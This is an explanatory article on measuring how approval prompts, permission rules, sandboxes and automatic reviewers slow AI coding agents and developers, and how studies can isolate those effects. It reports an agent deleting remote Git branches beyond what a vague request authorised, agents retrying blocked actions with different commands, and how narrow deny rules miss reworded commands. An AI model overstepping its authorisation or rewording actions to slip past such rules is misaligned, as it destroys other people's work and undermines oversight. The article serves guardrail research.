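# Measuring the productivity cost of safety friction in AI-assisted programming

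## What is safety friction in AI-assisted programming?

Safety friction is the time, attention and work that a programmer using an AI coding agent, or the agent itself, loses to safety checks. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by editing files, running commands and using other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's coding agent. These agents often run on the developer's own machine, with access to its files and to the network, so a mistaken action can delete work or leak a password. To prevent that, companies add guardrails that require approval for, limit or block an agent's actions. But a developer who has to approve forty commands in an afternoon loses time, and an agent that can't download a library may leave its task unfinished.

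### How an agent works through a task

In an agent, a language model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Each action is a tool call, such as reading a file, changing one, or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A guardrail can hold a call until somebody approves it, or let it run but restrict what the command can reach. It can also screen the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, describes a scan that checks web pages and command output for hidden instructions before the model reads them.

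Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing test and clean up old branches." A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. A branch is a separate line of work in the version-control system Git. It can exist on the developer's machine, on a server shared with colleagues (a "remote" branch), or both. The agent might run the tests, read the relevant files, edit one of them, run the tests again, list the branches and delete some.

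The failing test in this task comes from *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), which describes how Kiro, when asked to fix one, used to pause for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file and again before rerunning the tests. The branch cleanup comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The task therefore combines several harmless calls with one that could destroy other people's work, and all of them look like routine programming.

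### The same task under five arrangements

The simplest guardrail is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or deny one action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code launched with this design. The agent could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. On the example task, the developer answers three prompts for the test and at least one more for the branches. Each prompt takes the developer's attention and leaves the agent idle until the developer answers. A prompt can in principle stop any mistake, because only the developer knows what "old branches" meant. But it works only if the developer reads the fourth prompt as carefully as the first, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person sees more prompts, makes that less likely. Even a tool that relies on prompts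 does not show one before every action. In one week of Kiro's interactive command-line sessions, Giri and Raina counted prompts before 15.8% of tool calls.

Written rules let the developer make some permission decisions before the task begins. The developer lists commands that the agent may always run, commands it may never run, and perhaps some that always require a prompt. A starter set in course slides from UT Austin allows file searches and `git status`, and denies administrator commands and forced pushes, which overwrite history on the shared server. If the developer adds a rule that allows the test command, the agent can run the tests without asking. Branch deletion is harder to cover, because a deny rule written for `git push --force` does not match `git push origin --delete`, which removes a remote branch. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands that begin with `git push` does not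 match the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`, and that a narrow allow rule can permit a destructive argument its writer did not anticipate. Rules therefore prevent only the errors that somebody foresaw, in the wording they foresaw. Developers also spend time writing and maintaining the rules, and a deny rule that is too broad blocks useful work.

A sandbox works regardless of how a command is worded, because the operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex these limits also apply to any program the agent starts, such as Git or a test runner. Under Codex's usual settings, the agent can write inside the project folder and has no network access. It can fix the test without prompting the developer, provided the tests need no network. Deleting a remote branch does need the network, so the command fails or Codex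 asks the developer. A sandbox is meant to contain damage whether the agent misread the request or followed malicious instructions on a web page. It doesn't prevent damage within its limits, so if the whole project is writable, the agent can delete a local branch that has no other copy. The friction comes from failed commands and the configuration work left to the developer. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings.

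An automatic reviewer is a model that allows, blocks or escalates the agent's actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the developer's own rules apply first. After that, reads and edits inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review, while shell commands and network requests go to the reviewing model. The remote deletion would go to that model, and Anthropic writes that auto mode would block it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, perhaps deleting only local branches or asking the developer which ones to remove. The friction mostly affects the agent, which has to retry blocked actions and wait for each verdict. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer for approval.

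When the reviewer wrongly blocks an action, the developer also has to restate the request more exactly. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It withholds the agent's explanations and command output from the reviewer so that neither can sway the verdict. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives relevant command output and rules only on requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Kiro's reviewer asks the developer when it can't decide, and Amazon charges the user's plan for each review.

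A developer can also switch the checks off, with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, `trust-all-tools` in Kiro or Full Access in Codex. The tool then runs the test fix without interruption, but it doesn't stop the deletion either. Apart from a few checks that Claude Code keeps, for instance on commands that would erase the user's home directory, the setting prevents only the errors that the model avoids by itself. The branches may belong to a colleague who never chose the setting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. It is still useful for measuring friction, as the nearest thing to a frictionless baseline.

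### Actions, plans and finished code

Developers also approve plans and review finished code, which are easily confused with approving an action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the developer accepts it. A plan for the example task might include the line "delete remote branches older than six months", which would reveal the misunderstanding before any command ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate does not mean that users catch more harm by reviewing plans, because the rejection button in plan mode reads "No, keep planning" and the 39% includes people who simply wanted a different design.

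Code review comes at the end, when the developer reads a line-by-line list of what changed. That list includes the repaired test, but not the deleted branches or a password that the agent read along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found little sign that developers who review code carefully also approve actions carefully. Of the 105 who said they checked all or most of the agent's code with care, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance. These are self-reports from a sample that was not representative, so the percentages may not hold for developers at large, but they are enough to rule out treating careful code review as a stand-in for careful approval.

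Some oversight happens without an approval prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. A developer who sees fewer prompts may therefore spend some of the saved time watching the agent or reading its changes.

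### What the main tools do by default

Most developers encounter guardrails through a tool's default settings, which changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March. It opened the mode to all users on 10 July, according to an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API stayed with manual approval at first. Anthropic has since extended the new default to every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

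OpenAI has not gone as far. For most tasks it recommends a setting called "Ask for approval", which lets Codex work freely inside a sandbox but requires a person to approve anything beyond it. The desktop app offers automatic review and full access only after the user enables them in the settings. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) notes that Codex has retired its old policy of prompting before every change, so a team that wants prompts for actions inside the sandbox now has to write rules for them. Kiro added its automatic reviewer on 10 November and leaves it off by default. GitHub's coding agent relies on a different limit. According to Salerno and colleagues, it can commit code to a dedicated branch but cannot push directly to the project's default branch.

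Of Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, only Claude Code now uses a model to approve actions by default. The companies give much the same reason for building automatic reviewers. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent prompts frustrate users into switching to full access, writing overly permissive rules or approving commands they do not understand. That is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI staff describing their company's product, and a company that sells agents benefits when they run for longer.

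### The measurement question

For all these arrangements, the question is how completion time and errors differ between two guardrail settings when the developers and tasks are the same. Completion time runs from the start of a task until somebody accepts the result as correct. If T(A) and E(A) are the average completion time and average number of errors under setting A, and T(B) and E(B) are the same quantities under setting B, the answer is the two differences T(B) − T(A) and E(B) − E(A). Both are needed because a setting can easily be faster but more harmful.

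Measuring safety friction requires comparing two settings, and the choice of settings can reverse the conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is a substantial improvement for a developer who was running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for one who was reading every prompt carefully. A claim that a guardrail "saves time" or "improves safety" is incomplete without a stated alternative.

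Whether AI speeds up programming is a separate question from how much safety friction slows it down. A study cited by Wu and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The figure is dated because the tools were from early 2025. More importantly, the study compared work with AI to work without it, so its result can't show whether approval prompts caused any of the delay. Similarly, a large speed-up from today's agents wouldn't show that their guardrails cause no delay, since the same agents might be even faster under another setting.

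### Catch rate, miss rate and false-block rate

Three rates are the main measures of the errors that guardrails exist to prevent. An action counts as harmful here if it causes damage or exceeds what the user authorised. The table gives invented counts for a human or automatic reviewer that rules on 1,000 actions.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
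| Harmless actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the share that gets through, 2 of 10, or 20%. The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, 20 of 990, or about 2%. Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-block rate the false-positive rate.

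Harmful actions are rare in this example, as they are in most ordinary work, and that makes some natural summaries misleading. The false-block rate is only 2%, yet 20 of the 28 stops were mistakes, so a developer who looks only at the stops would think the reviewer hopeless. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this reviewer made the right decision on 978 of the 1,000 actions, while one who approved everything would have been right on 990 and caught none of the harmful actions.

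The share of actions that a reviewer denies can include both correct denials and false blocks. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7. That is about 1% of the reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions, but neither figure is a false-block rate because some or all of the seven denials may have been correct. To measure the false-block rate, someone has to label each action as harmful or harmless, and the text of the command isn't enough to decide. For example, whether deleting a remote branch is harmful depends on whether the developer wanted to delete remote branches or only local ones.

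## Which times and which errors should a study count?

Timing the whole task shows that one guardrail setting is slower than another, but not why. If approval prompts add ten minutes, the developer may have spent that time reading commands, or may have been away from the desk while the agent waited. Fewer prompts would reduce the reading time, while a louder notification would reduce the waiting time. A total error count is no more informative, because it counts a deleted branch the same as a misspelled label.

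### The parts of completion time

Guardrails can change five parts of completion time.

| Part | What happens | Who is busy with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working time | The model writes, tools run, an automatic reviewer gives its verdict | The agent |
| Idle time | A prompt waits and the developer has not yet turned to it | Nobody |
| Answering time | The developer reads the prompt, decides and responds | The developer |
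| Resumption time | The developer finds their place again in whatever the prompt interrupted | The developer |
| Repair time | Somebody undoes a mistake, works around a wrong block or redoes lost work | Either or both |

The table leaves out the developer's ordinary work, such as writing the request and reading the finished code, but a study still has to time it.

Approval prompts mainly add idle, answering and resumption time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), runtime approval is the only category of guardrail that pauses the agent until a human decides. Sandboxes and automatic reviewers mostly add working and repair time, at least until they pass a decision to the developer.

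An agent can stand idle indefinitely while it waits for a developer's approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tool calls, and reports that four set no time limit on approval requests. A harness could instead treat silence as a refusal after some minutes. This would reduce idle time, but the harness would also refuse harmless actions that the developer never saw, turning a delay into an error. Logs should therefore record whether a person refused an action, the request expired, or somebody stopped the session while the request was still open.

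The parts can also overlap. After the developer answers a prompt, the agent resumes work while the developer is still finding their place. Adding up the five totals would count that time twice, so a study needs to record when each interval starts and ends. It also needs to report attention time separately from completion time, because a guardrail can add a lot to one and little to the other.

### Getting back to work after an interruption

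Resumption time is the hardest part to estimate, and the best-known measurements are much older than coding agents. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed nearly 10,000 programming sessions that 85 programmers recorded in 2005. They counted a new session after any gap of at least 15 minutes in editor activity, and measured the "edit lag", the time from the programmer's return to the first edit. The lag was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained edits, and over 30 minutes in about 30%.

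How soon programmers began typing also depended on where they picked up. In a smaller set of recordings from 12 developers at one company, developers began typing within a minute in 35% of sessions when they continued in the method (a named block of code) they had last edited, and in 16% when they looked at other code first.

Those minutes should not be used in a calculation about approval prompts. The data include only breaks of 15 minutes or more. Parnin and Rugaber did not know what caused the breaks, and they suspected that the longest lags included debugging, which is useful work. They also cite an industrial study in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption, but that study covered workplace interruptions in general, not requests to approve a single command.

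*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, by Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, tested much shorter interruptions, closer in length to a safety prompt. Participants carried out a sequence of steps in which they had to remember their place. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other errors did not increase. If the result carries over, a prompt that takes six seconds to answer could reduce accuracy as well as take time. But the participants were 300 undergraduates, according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*, and the task was not programming.

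Programmers usually have more cues to help them resume. Parnin and Rugaber describe experiments in which visible cues, even a mouse cursor left in place, shortened the time people took to resume a task. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. A prompt that leaves the code in view may well delay programmers less than one that opens in another window. But none of these studies timed recovery from an approval prompt, so any figure for it is an assumption for now.

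### A 60-minute session

Suppose a developer works with one agent for an hour and answers 40 approval prompts. Reading and answering each prompt takes 6 seconds, or 4 minutes in total. Five of the prompts arrive while the developer is concentrating on another task, and resuming that task takes another 60 seconds each time, which adds 5 minutes. The prompts therefore take 9 minutes, or 15% of the session. If the work would have taken 51 minutes without them, they also made it about 18% longer, so a study should state which figure it reports.

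The 60 seconds is the least well-supported number in that sum. Using 10 seconds instead lowers the total to just under 5 minutes, or 8% of the session. Using 5 minutes, which a careless reader might take from the edit-lag data, raises it to 29 minutes, nearly half the session.

The prompts lengthened the task by the full 9 minutes only if the result had to wait for all of them. It probably did if the prompts interrupted the developer's work on another part of the same feature. If the developer was answering email, only the agent's 4-minute wait lengthened the task, and the other 5 minutes delayed the email.

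Running several agents widens the gap between the time the developer loses and the time each agent loses. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft, 8 of whom said they usually ran three sessions at once. Suppose that each of three agents produces 40 prompts an hour, and that the same share of prompts interrupts other work. The developer then loses 27 minutes, or 45% of the hour. Each agent loses 4 minutes, or about 7%, to its own 40 prompts, plus any time those prompts spend waiting behind the other agents' prompts. Measuring only how long each agent took would make this friction look mild.

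The pattern reverses when the developer is away. If a prompt appears two minutes into a 20-minute break, it adds 18 minutes to the completion time but takes 6 seconds of the developer's attention.

Shorter absences are common too. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, logged 16 employees of a large technology company while agents made video clips or web prototypes for them. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs. If 35% of the 40 prompts in the example, or 14, appeared while the developer was elsewhere, and each went unanswered for 30 seconds, the agent would be idle for another 7 minutes. This is only an illustration, because the 30 seconds is invented and Pu and colleagues timed waits for whole agent turns.

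Long and colleagues interviewed developers and found that the events they most reliably missed were the ones that need an answer, errors and requests for clarification. One developer described coming back to a session to find it "stuck there". The researchers then built a tool with a dashboard that flags agents in need of input, and 16 developers worked for 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes without. They completed an average of 5.69 of six assigned tickets with the tool and 4.19 without it, and their tickets per minute rose by 63% with the tool. The tool also planned the work and kept notes on each session, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from answering agents sooner.

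### Four kinds of error

A study of guardrails should count four kinds of error separately. The first two are harmful actions, which the miss rate counts, and wrongly blocked actions, which the false-block rate counts. The other two are *defects*, which are faults in code the developer accepts, and *wrongly abandoned tasks*, which the agent or the developer gives up even though the agent could have finished them without exceeding its authority.

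Approval prompts exist to prevent harmful actions. They may do little to reduce defects, and they can cause wrongly blocked actions and abandoned tasks. The invented counts below show the effect of adding all four together.

| Errors per 100 tasks | No checks | Approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in accepted code | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful actions let through | 4 | 1 |
| Wrongly blocked actions | 0 | 2 |
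| Wrongly abandoned tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

The prompts left the total number of errors unchanged because they prevented three harmful actions but also caused two wrong blocks and one abandoned task. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the three actions would have destroyed.

A study should also record what happens after each block. After a wrong block, an agent may find another route in seconds or may give up on the whole task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let developers distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. Where a tool offers only "deny", an agent may abandon the task when the developer meant to reject one action, or try the same thing with a different command when the developer meant to reject the whole approach. A count of denials would not distinguish between these outcomes.

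Severity matters because a count gives the same weight to a deleted local branch, which the developer can restore in a minute, and a deleted customer database. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. For each harmful action, a study can record what was affected, who owned it, whether anyone could undo the damage and how long the repair took.

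A study should record reversibility separately because repair time covers only damage that somebody can repair. Restoring a deleted branch from a backup might add 20 minutes to the task. If there is no backup and nobody tries to recreate the work, the deletion adds no time, so the permanent loss would look like the smaller mistake if the study measured only completion time. A leaked password is partly reversible, since the developer can replace it in minutes but can't retrieve whatever an intruder has already copied.

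### When to stop the clock

A study can count errors when the developer submits the code, when a colleague reviews it, or after the software has run in production for a while. Experiments tend to stop early. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues in software the developers had worked on before. A task normally ended when the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it. Long and colleagues left code review and merging out of their tasks. This made sense for a study of coordination, but it meant that no reviewer had a chance to find faults.

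Other experiments do report correctness alongside time. *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (Qiao and Haque, 2025) reports that 18 graduate students finished changes to existing software faster with GitHub Copilot than without it, and that their code passed more tests. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's agent with its question-answering assistant among 24 developers. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7%, but correctness did not significantly improve. With 24 people, correctness may still have changed by an amount the study was too small to detect. Neither study compared guardrail settings.

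Stopping the clock at submission biases a study against guardrails, because prompts take up time before submission, whereas much of the damage they prevent would have come to light afterwards. Suppose that prompts add 9 minutes to each task, and that without them one task in 20 causes damage that takes four hours to repair after submission, an average of 12 minutes per task. If the prompts prevent all of the damage, a study that stops at submission shows a loss of 9 minutes per task, while one that includes the repairs shows a gain of 3 minutes. If they prevent only half of it, the longer study still shows a loss of 3 minutes.

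Counting errors at later stages also has weaknesses. The number of faults found in review depends on how carefully reviewers look. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which AI-co-authored code changes were merged faster, and received fewer recorded comments, than changes by people alone. Either cleaner code or less careful review could explain this. Faults in production may appear months later, after other people have edited the same files, which makes them hard to connect with a guardrail setting. Counting errors at each stage and reporting the stages separately at least shows how much the result depends on when errors are counted.

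Time limits can also make tasks seem quicker than they are. Half of the developers in Long and colleagues' experiment did not finish all six tickets in the 20 minutes they had without the dashboard. The average time on task without the dashboard, 16.3 minutes, therefore understates how long all six tickets would have taken. In their study plan, *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers’ Frustration and Productivity?*, Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem. They plan to divide the share of the task completed by the time spent, and to allow 120 minutes for tasks that should take less than 60.

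### Working code that its author does not understand

A program that is correct at submission can still have a cost that completion time and error counts do not measure. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files and let the student accept or reject the changes. The other was a chatbot that could not see the code and gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

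The game was scored on a 15-item rubric. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

The agent group finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but understood the result less well. When shown a piece of their code next to an equivalent version, agent users picked the right one 59% of the time, against 96% for chatbot users and 50% for guessing. That gap isn't very surprising, since people tend to recognise what they have typed. The gap on questions about the purpose of a piece of code is more worrying, at 63% against 86%. Agent users also did worse at identifying the names of elements and functions in their code, at 70% against 79%. The groups scored about the same only on predicting how a change would affect the website, at 74% and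 75%.

When the students extended their games, the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. In their statistical model, the better code that agent users started from added about 18 percentage points on the extension task, and their weaker comprehension subtracted about 20. Random assignment supports the comparison between the tools, but the estimates of these two effects rest on correlations among 54 students.

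The experiment compared an agent with a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether approval prompts help developers understand their code. A comparison within the agent group is more relevant. The seven students who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who at some point let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. Both averages were below the chatbot group's. But the students chose how to review, and those who went file by file had also scored higher on a web-development quiz beforehand (71% against 60%). A guardrail study could test the effect by assigning the review setting at random and adding a short comprehension quiz, which would add little work compared with the rest of the experiment.

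### Recording the time

The agent's own log is the natural place to start because it can record to the second when each tool call began, when a prompt appeared and when the developer answered. These timestamps separate working time from waiting time, but they don't show how much of the wait the developer spent idle and how much answering. A 40-second gap looks the same whether the developer read the prompt for 40 seconds or came back after 35 and clicked "allow".

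Pu and colleagues narrowed this gap by logging which browser tab was active. But one participant stayed on the agent's tab while reaching for a phone, which such a log would record as attention. To protect privacy, they did not record what people did on other tabs, so the log could not separate work on the task, which belongs in attention time, from unrelated activity. They learned only from participants' own accounts that one was brainstorming a restaurant name for the task and another was shopping for a gift.

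Parnin and Rugaber measured edit lags using editor plug-ins, which record typing and movement through the code. Plug-ins can't distinguish a break from work outside the editor, such as searching for example code. The two data sets also defined an edit differently, with one registering an edit roughly every word and the other every line. Coding agents create a more basic problem, because when the agent does the typing, the first edit no longer shows that the developer is back at work. The developer's next instruction, or the first file they open, would be a better marker.

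Screen recordings capture reading and switching that plug-ins miss, but somebody has to watch them and label what the developer is doing. This labelling can be reliable. When two researchers on Kumar and colleagues' *Sharp Tools* independently labelled the same session, their agreement on the developer's actions was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The team chose not to analyse how long activities took, because they had asked participants to think aloud, and talking can change the pace of work. A study that needs durations should let people work in silence and interview them afterwards. Recordings also don't show where the developer is looking unless the researchers add a camera or an eye tracker.

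Self-reports are easy to collect, and they are the most direct way to learn why a developer approved something. They are poor at measuring speed. In the 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation group, open-source developers felt faster while AI slowed them down. Self-reports can be better at measuring understanding. In (Im)Paired Programming, students' ratings of how well they understood their code correlated with their scores on questions about it. People can probably tell that they don't understand a function more easily than they can tell that an afternoon's work took 10% longer.

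Each instrument has different weaknesses, so some researchers combine several. Guglielmi and colleagues plan to follow at least 32 developers with an editor plug-in, screen recordings and a wristband that measures variation in heart rate, and to compare the 30 seconds before and after each interruption by Copilot. Their plan covers code suggestions and contains no results yet. If used for approval prompts, the same set-up would record when each prompt appeared and what the developer was doing then, which is the minimum needed to separate idle time from answering time.

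## How can a study isolate the effect of a guardrail?

The simplest way to measure a guardrail's effect is to compare the weeks before and after a company introduces it. Suppose that on 1 March, a company with 20 teams turns on approval prompts for every shell command, after an agent deleted a shared test database. Average completion time falls from 60 minutes in February to 57 minutes in April, so the prompts appear to have made developers faster.

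But other things changed over those weeks. The agent's vendor may have released a better model, which would shorten tasks under any setting. The developers had more practice in writing requests. The tasks may have been easier, for instance if routine maintenance followed a deadline in March. Even a planned experiment can end up running a different model than intended. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a file of written rules, and one agent ran its default model instead of the version registered in advance.

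Companies tend to add guardrails after a bad month, which distorts a comparison of errors before and after the change. If agents cause one damaging incident a month on average and February happened to have three, April will probably have fewer whatever the company does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Developers who have just watched colleagues rebuild a database may also supervise their agents more closely for a while, with or without prompts.

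### Comparison teams and staggered rollouts

A comparison group can account for changes that affect everyone. Suppose that only ten of the company's teams add prompts in March.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that added prompts | 60 min | 57 min | −3 min |
| Teams that did not | 60 min | 50 min | −10 min |

The new model and the extra practice presumably explain why the second group's tasks became 10 minutes shorter. Without prompts, the first group should have reached 50 minutes too, so the prompts added an estimated 7 minutes, or 14%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had added prompts. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but not whether they would have done so in April without the prompts.

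The assumption is least plausible when teams choose their own settings. A team that handles customer data may add prompts and also start testing its code more thoroughly, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the extra testing time to the prompts. Studies of public code have the same problem. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, point out that some agents' configuration files, stored alongside the code, record which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval. Researchers could therefore compare projects that give agents more and less autonomy. But they also warn that such traces are partial, differ between agents and change quickly. Cautious projects probably also differ from permissive ones in more than their settings.

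Surveys can't separate cause from effect either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. Frequent interruptions might wear people down until they stop reading, or developers who struggle to follow an agent's code might find every interruption more demanding.

In a staggered rollout, all the teams get the guardrail, but at different times. A company could put its 20 teams in random order and switch on prompts for four of them each month from March to July. In April, eight teams would have prompts and 12 would not, so a model released that month would affect both groups. This design suits managers who don't want to leave any team permanently unprotected. By July, however, no comparison teams remain, and the teams that switched in March have had months to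 write permission rules or grow tired of prompts. A good analysis therefore estimates the effect separately by how long a team has had the guardrail. The order also has to be random. Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages, but by subscription plan, so its early and late groups differed in more than timing.

### Randomising by task, by developer or by order

A study can isolate a guardrail's effect by having the tool randomly turn prompts on or off at the start of each task, rather than letting the developer choose. The two groups of tasks will then, on average, contain the same mix of developers, models and difficulty. Because each developer works under both settings, a few unusually fast developers can't skew the result.

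Randomising by task works poorly for effects that build up. Approval fatigue may take days of prompts to develop, and a developer who sees prompts on every other task may never reach it. Randomising by developer solves this because each person keeps one setting for the whole study and can form the habits that go with it. However, it requires a larger study, because differences in speed between developers no longer cancel out.

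A crossover design is a compromise between the two. Half the developers work with prompts and then without them, for two weeks each, while the other half do the reverse. Each developer serves as their own comparison, and each setting lasts long enough for some habits to form. If everyone gets faster in the second two weeks, both settings benefit equally.

### Carryover and blinding

Crossover designs assume that the first setting does not affect behaviour under the second, which is doubtful for guardrails. A developer who caught a dangerous command in the first fortnight, with prompts on, may watch the agent more closely in the second, with prompts off. The period without prompts would then look safer than it normally is, and the study would underestimate how much the prompts improve safety.

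*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong carryover can be. The researchers gave each of 36 Python programmers two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent, and varied the order between people. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others had either a silent defect that passed the automatic checks or a defect that made the checks fail visibly. In the first round, the programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). In the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%).

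The alertness seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between. These numbers are small, and different tasks fell in different positions, although the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the effect is real, a developer's catch rate depends on what happened ten minutes earlier as well as on the guardrail. Varying the order spreads such effects evenly over the conditions but does not remove them.

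Researchers can leave a gap between the two periods, discard the first tasks after each switch, or compare only the first periods, which gives up half the data. They should also clear any permission rules the developer saved, since an "always allow" from the first period would suppress prompts in the second. They should control for practice too. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gave participants an unscored training task on each interface so that neither was more familiar. *Sidekick* (2026), which tested how people multitask while an agent works, had participants complete a session without the agent at the beginning and another at the end. The two sessions give a baseline for each person and would show whether practice or tiredness had shifted it.

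Blinding, which means hiding who got which treatment, is only partly possible. Developers will notice whether they are answering prompts, and those who think prompts are pointless may rush through them. Researchers can at least avoid announcing what they expect to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of permission designs, Yan (2026) told participants only that the research concerned collaboration with an AI assistant. The people who score the finished work need not know which setting a developer used. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 16 developers to two interfaces for a coding agent and removed the group labels before scoring. Blinding is easier when comparing two automatic reviewers, because developers see only the occasional block.

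### Developers who switch the guardrail off

Developers will turn off approval prompts in some of the tasks assigned to have them. Suppose they do so in a quarter of those tasks, and that tasks assigned to have prompts take 57 minutes on average while the others take 51. The *effect of assignment* is 6 minutes. The *effect of use* is the time that prompts add when developers leave them on. If assignment makes no difference in the tasks where developers turn prompts off, the whole delay comes from the other three-quarters, and the effect of use is an average of 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 minutes per task.

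Comparing tasks that had prompts on with tasks that had them off would underestimate how much prompts slow developers down. Developers are most likely to turn prompts off when a task produces a lot of them, so the tasks left with prompts on would be the ones that produce few.

The effect of assignment and the effect of use can favour different guardrails when the outcome is errors. Suppose that prompts let through 2 of every 10 harmful actions, an automatic reviewer lets through 3, and full access lets through all 10. Prompts are safer than the reviewer for a developer who uses them. But if a quarter of the developers assigned to prompts switch to full access, that group lets through 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 of every 10, more than the reviewer group does. A study should report both effects, because a company choosing a default needs the effect of assignment and a designer improving the prompt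 needs the effect of use.

A similar bias affects any rate that counts only the prompts people saw. In Yan's study, some participants answered a prompt for every action, while others wrote rules in advance that blocked or allowed some actions automatically. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those asked about everything. But their rules had handled some of the unauthorised actions, mostly by blocking them. Across all the unauthorised actions, 60.4% went through in the rule-writing group, which narrows the gap between the groups from about 26 percentage points to 20.

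### METR's trials of AI access

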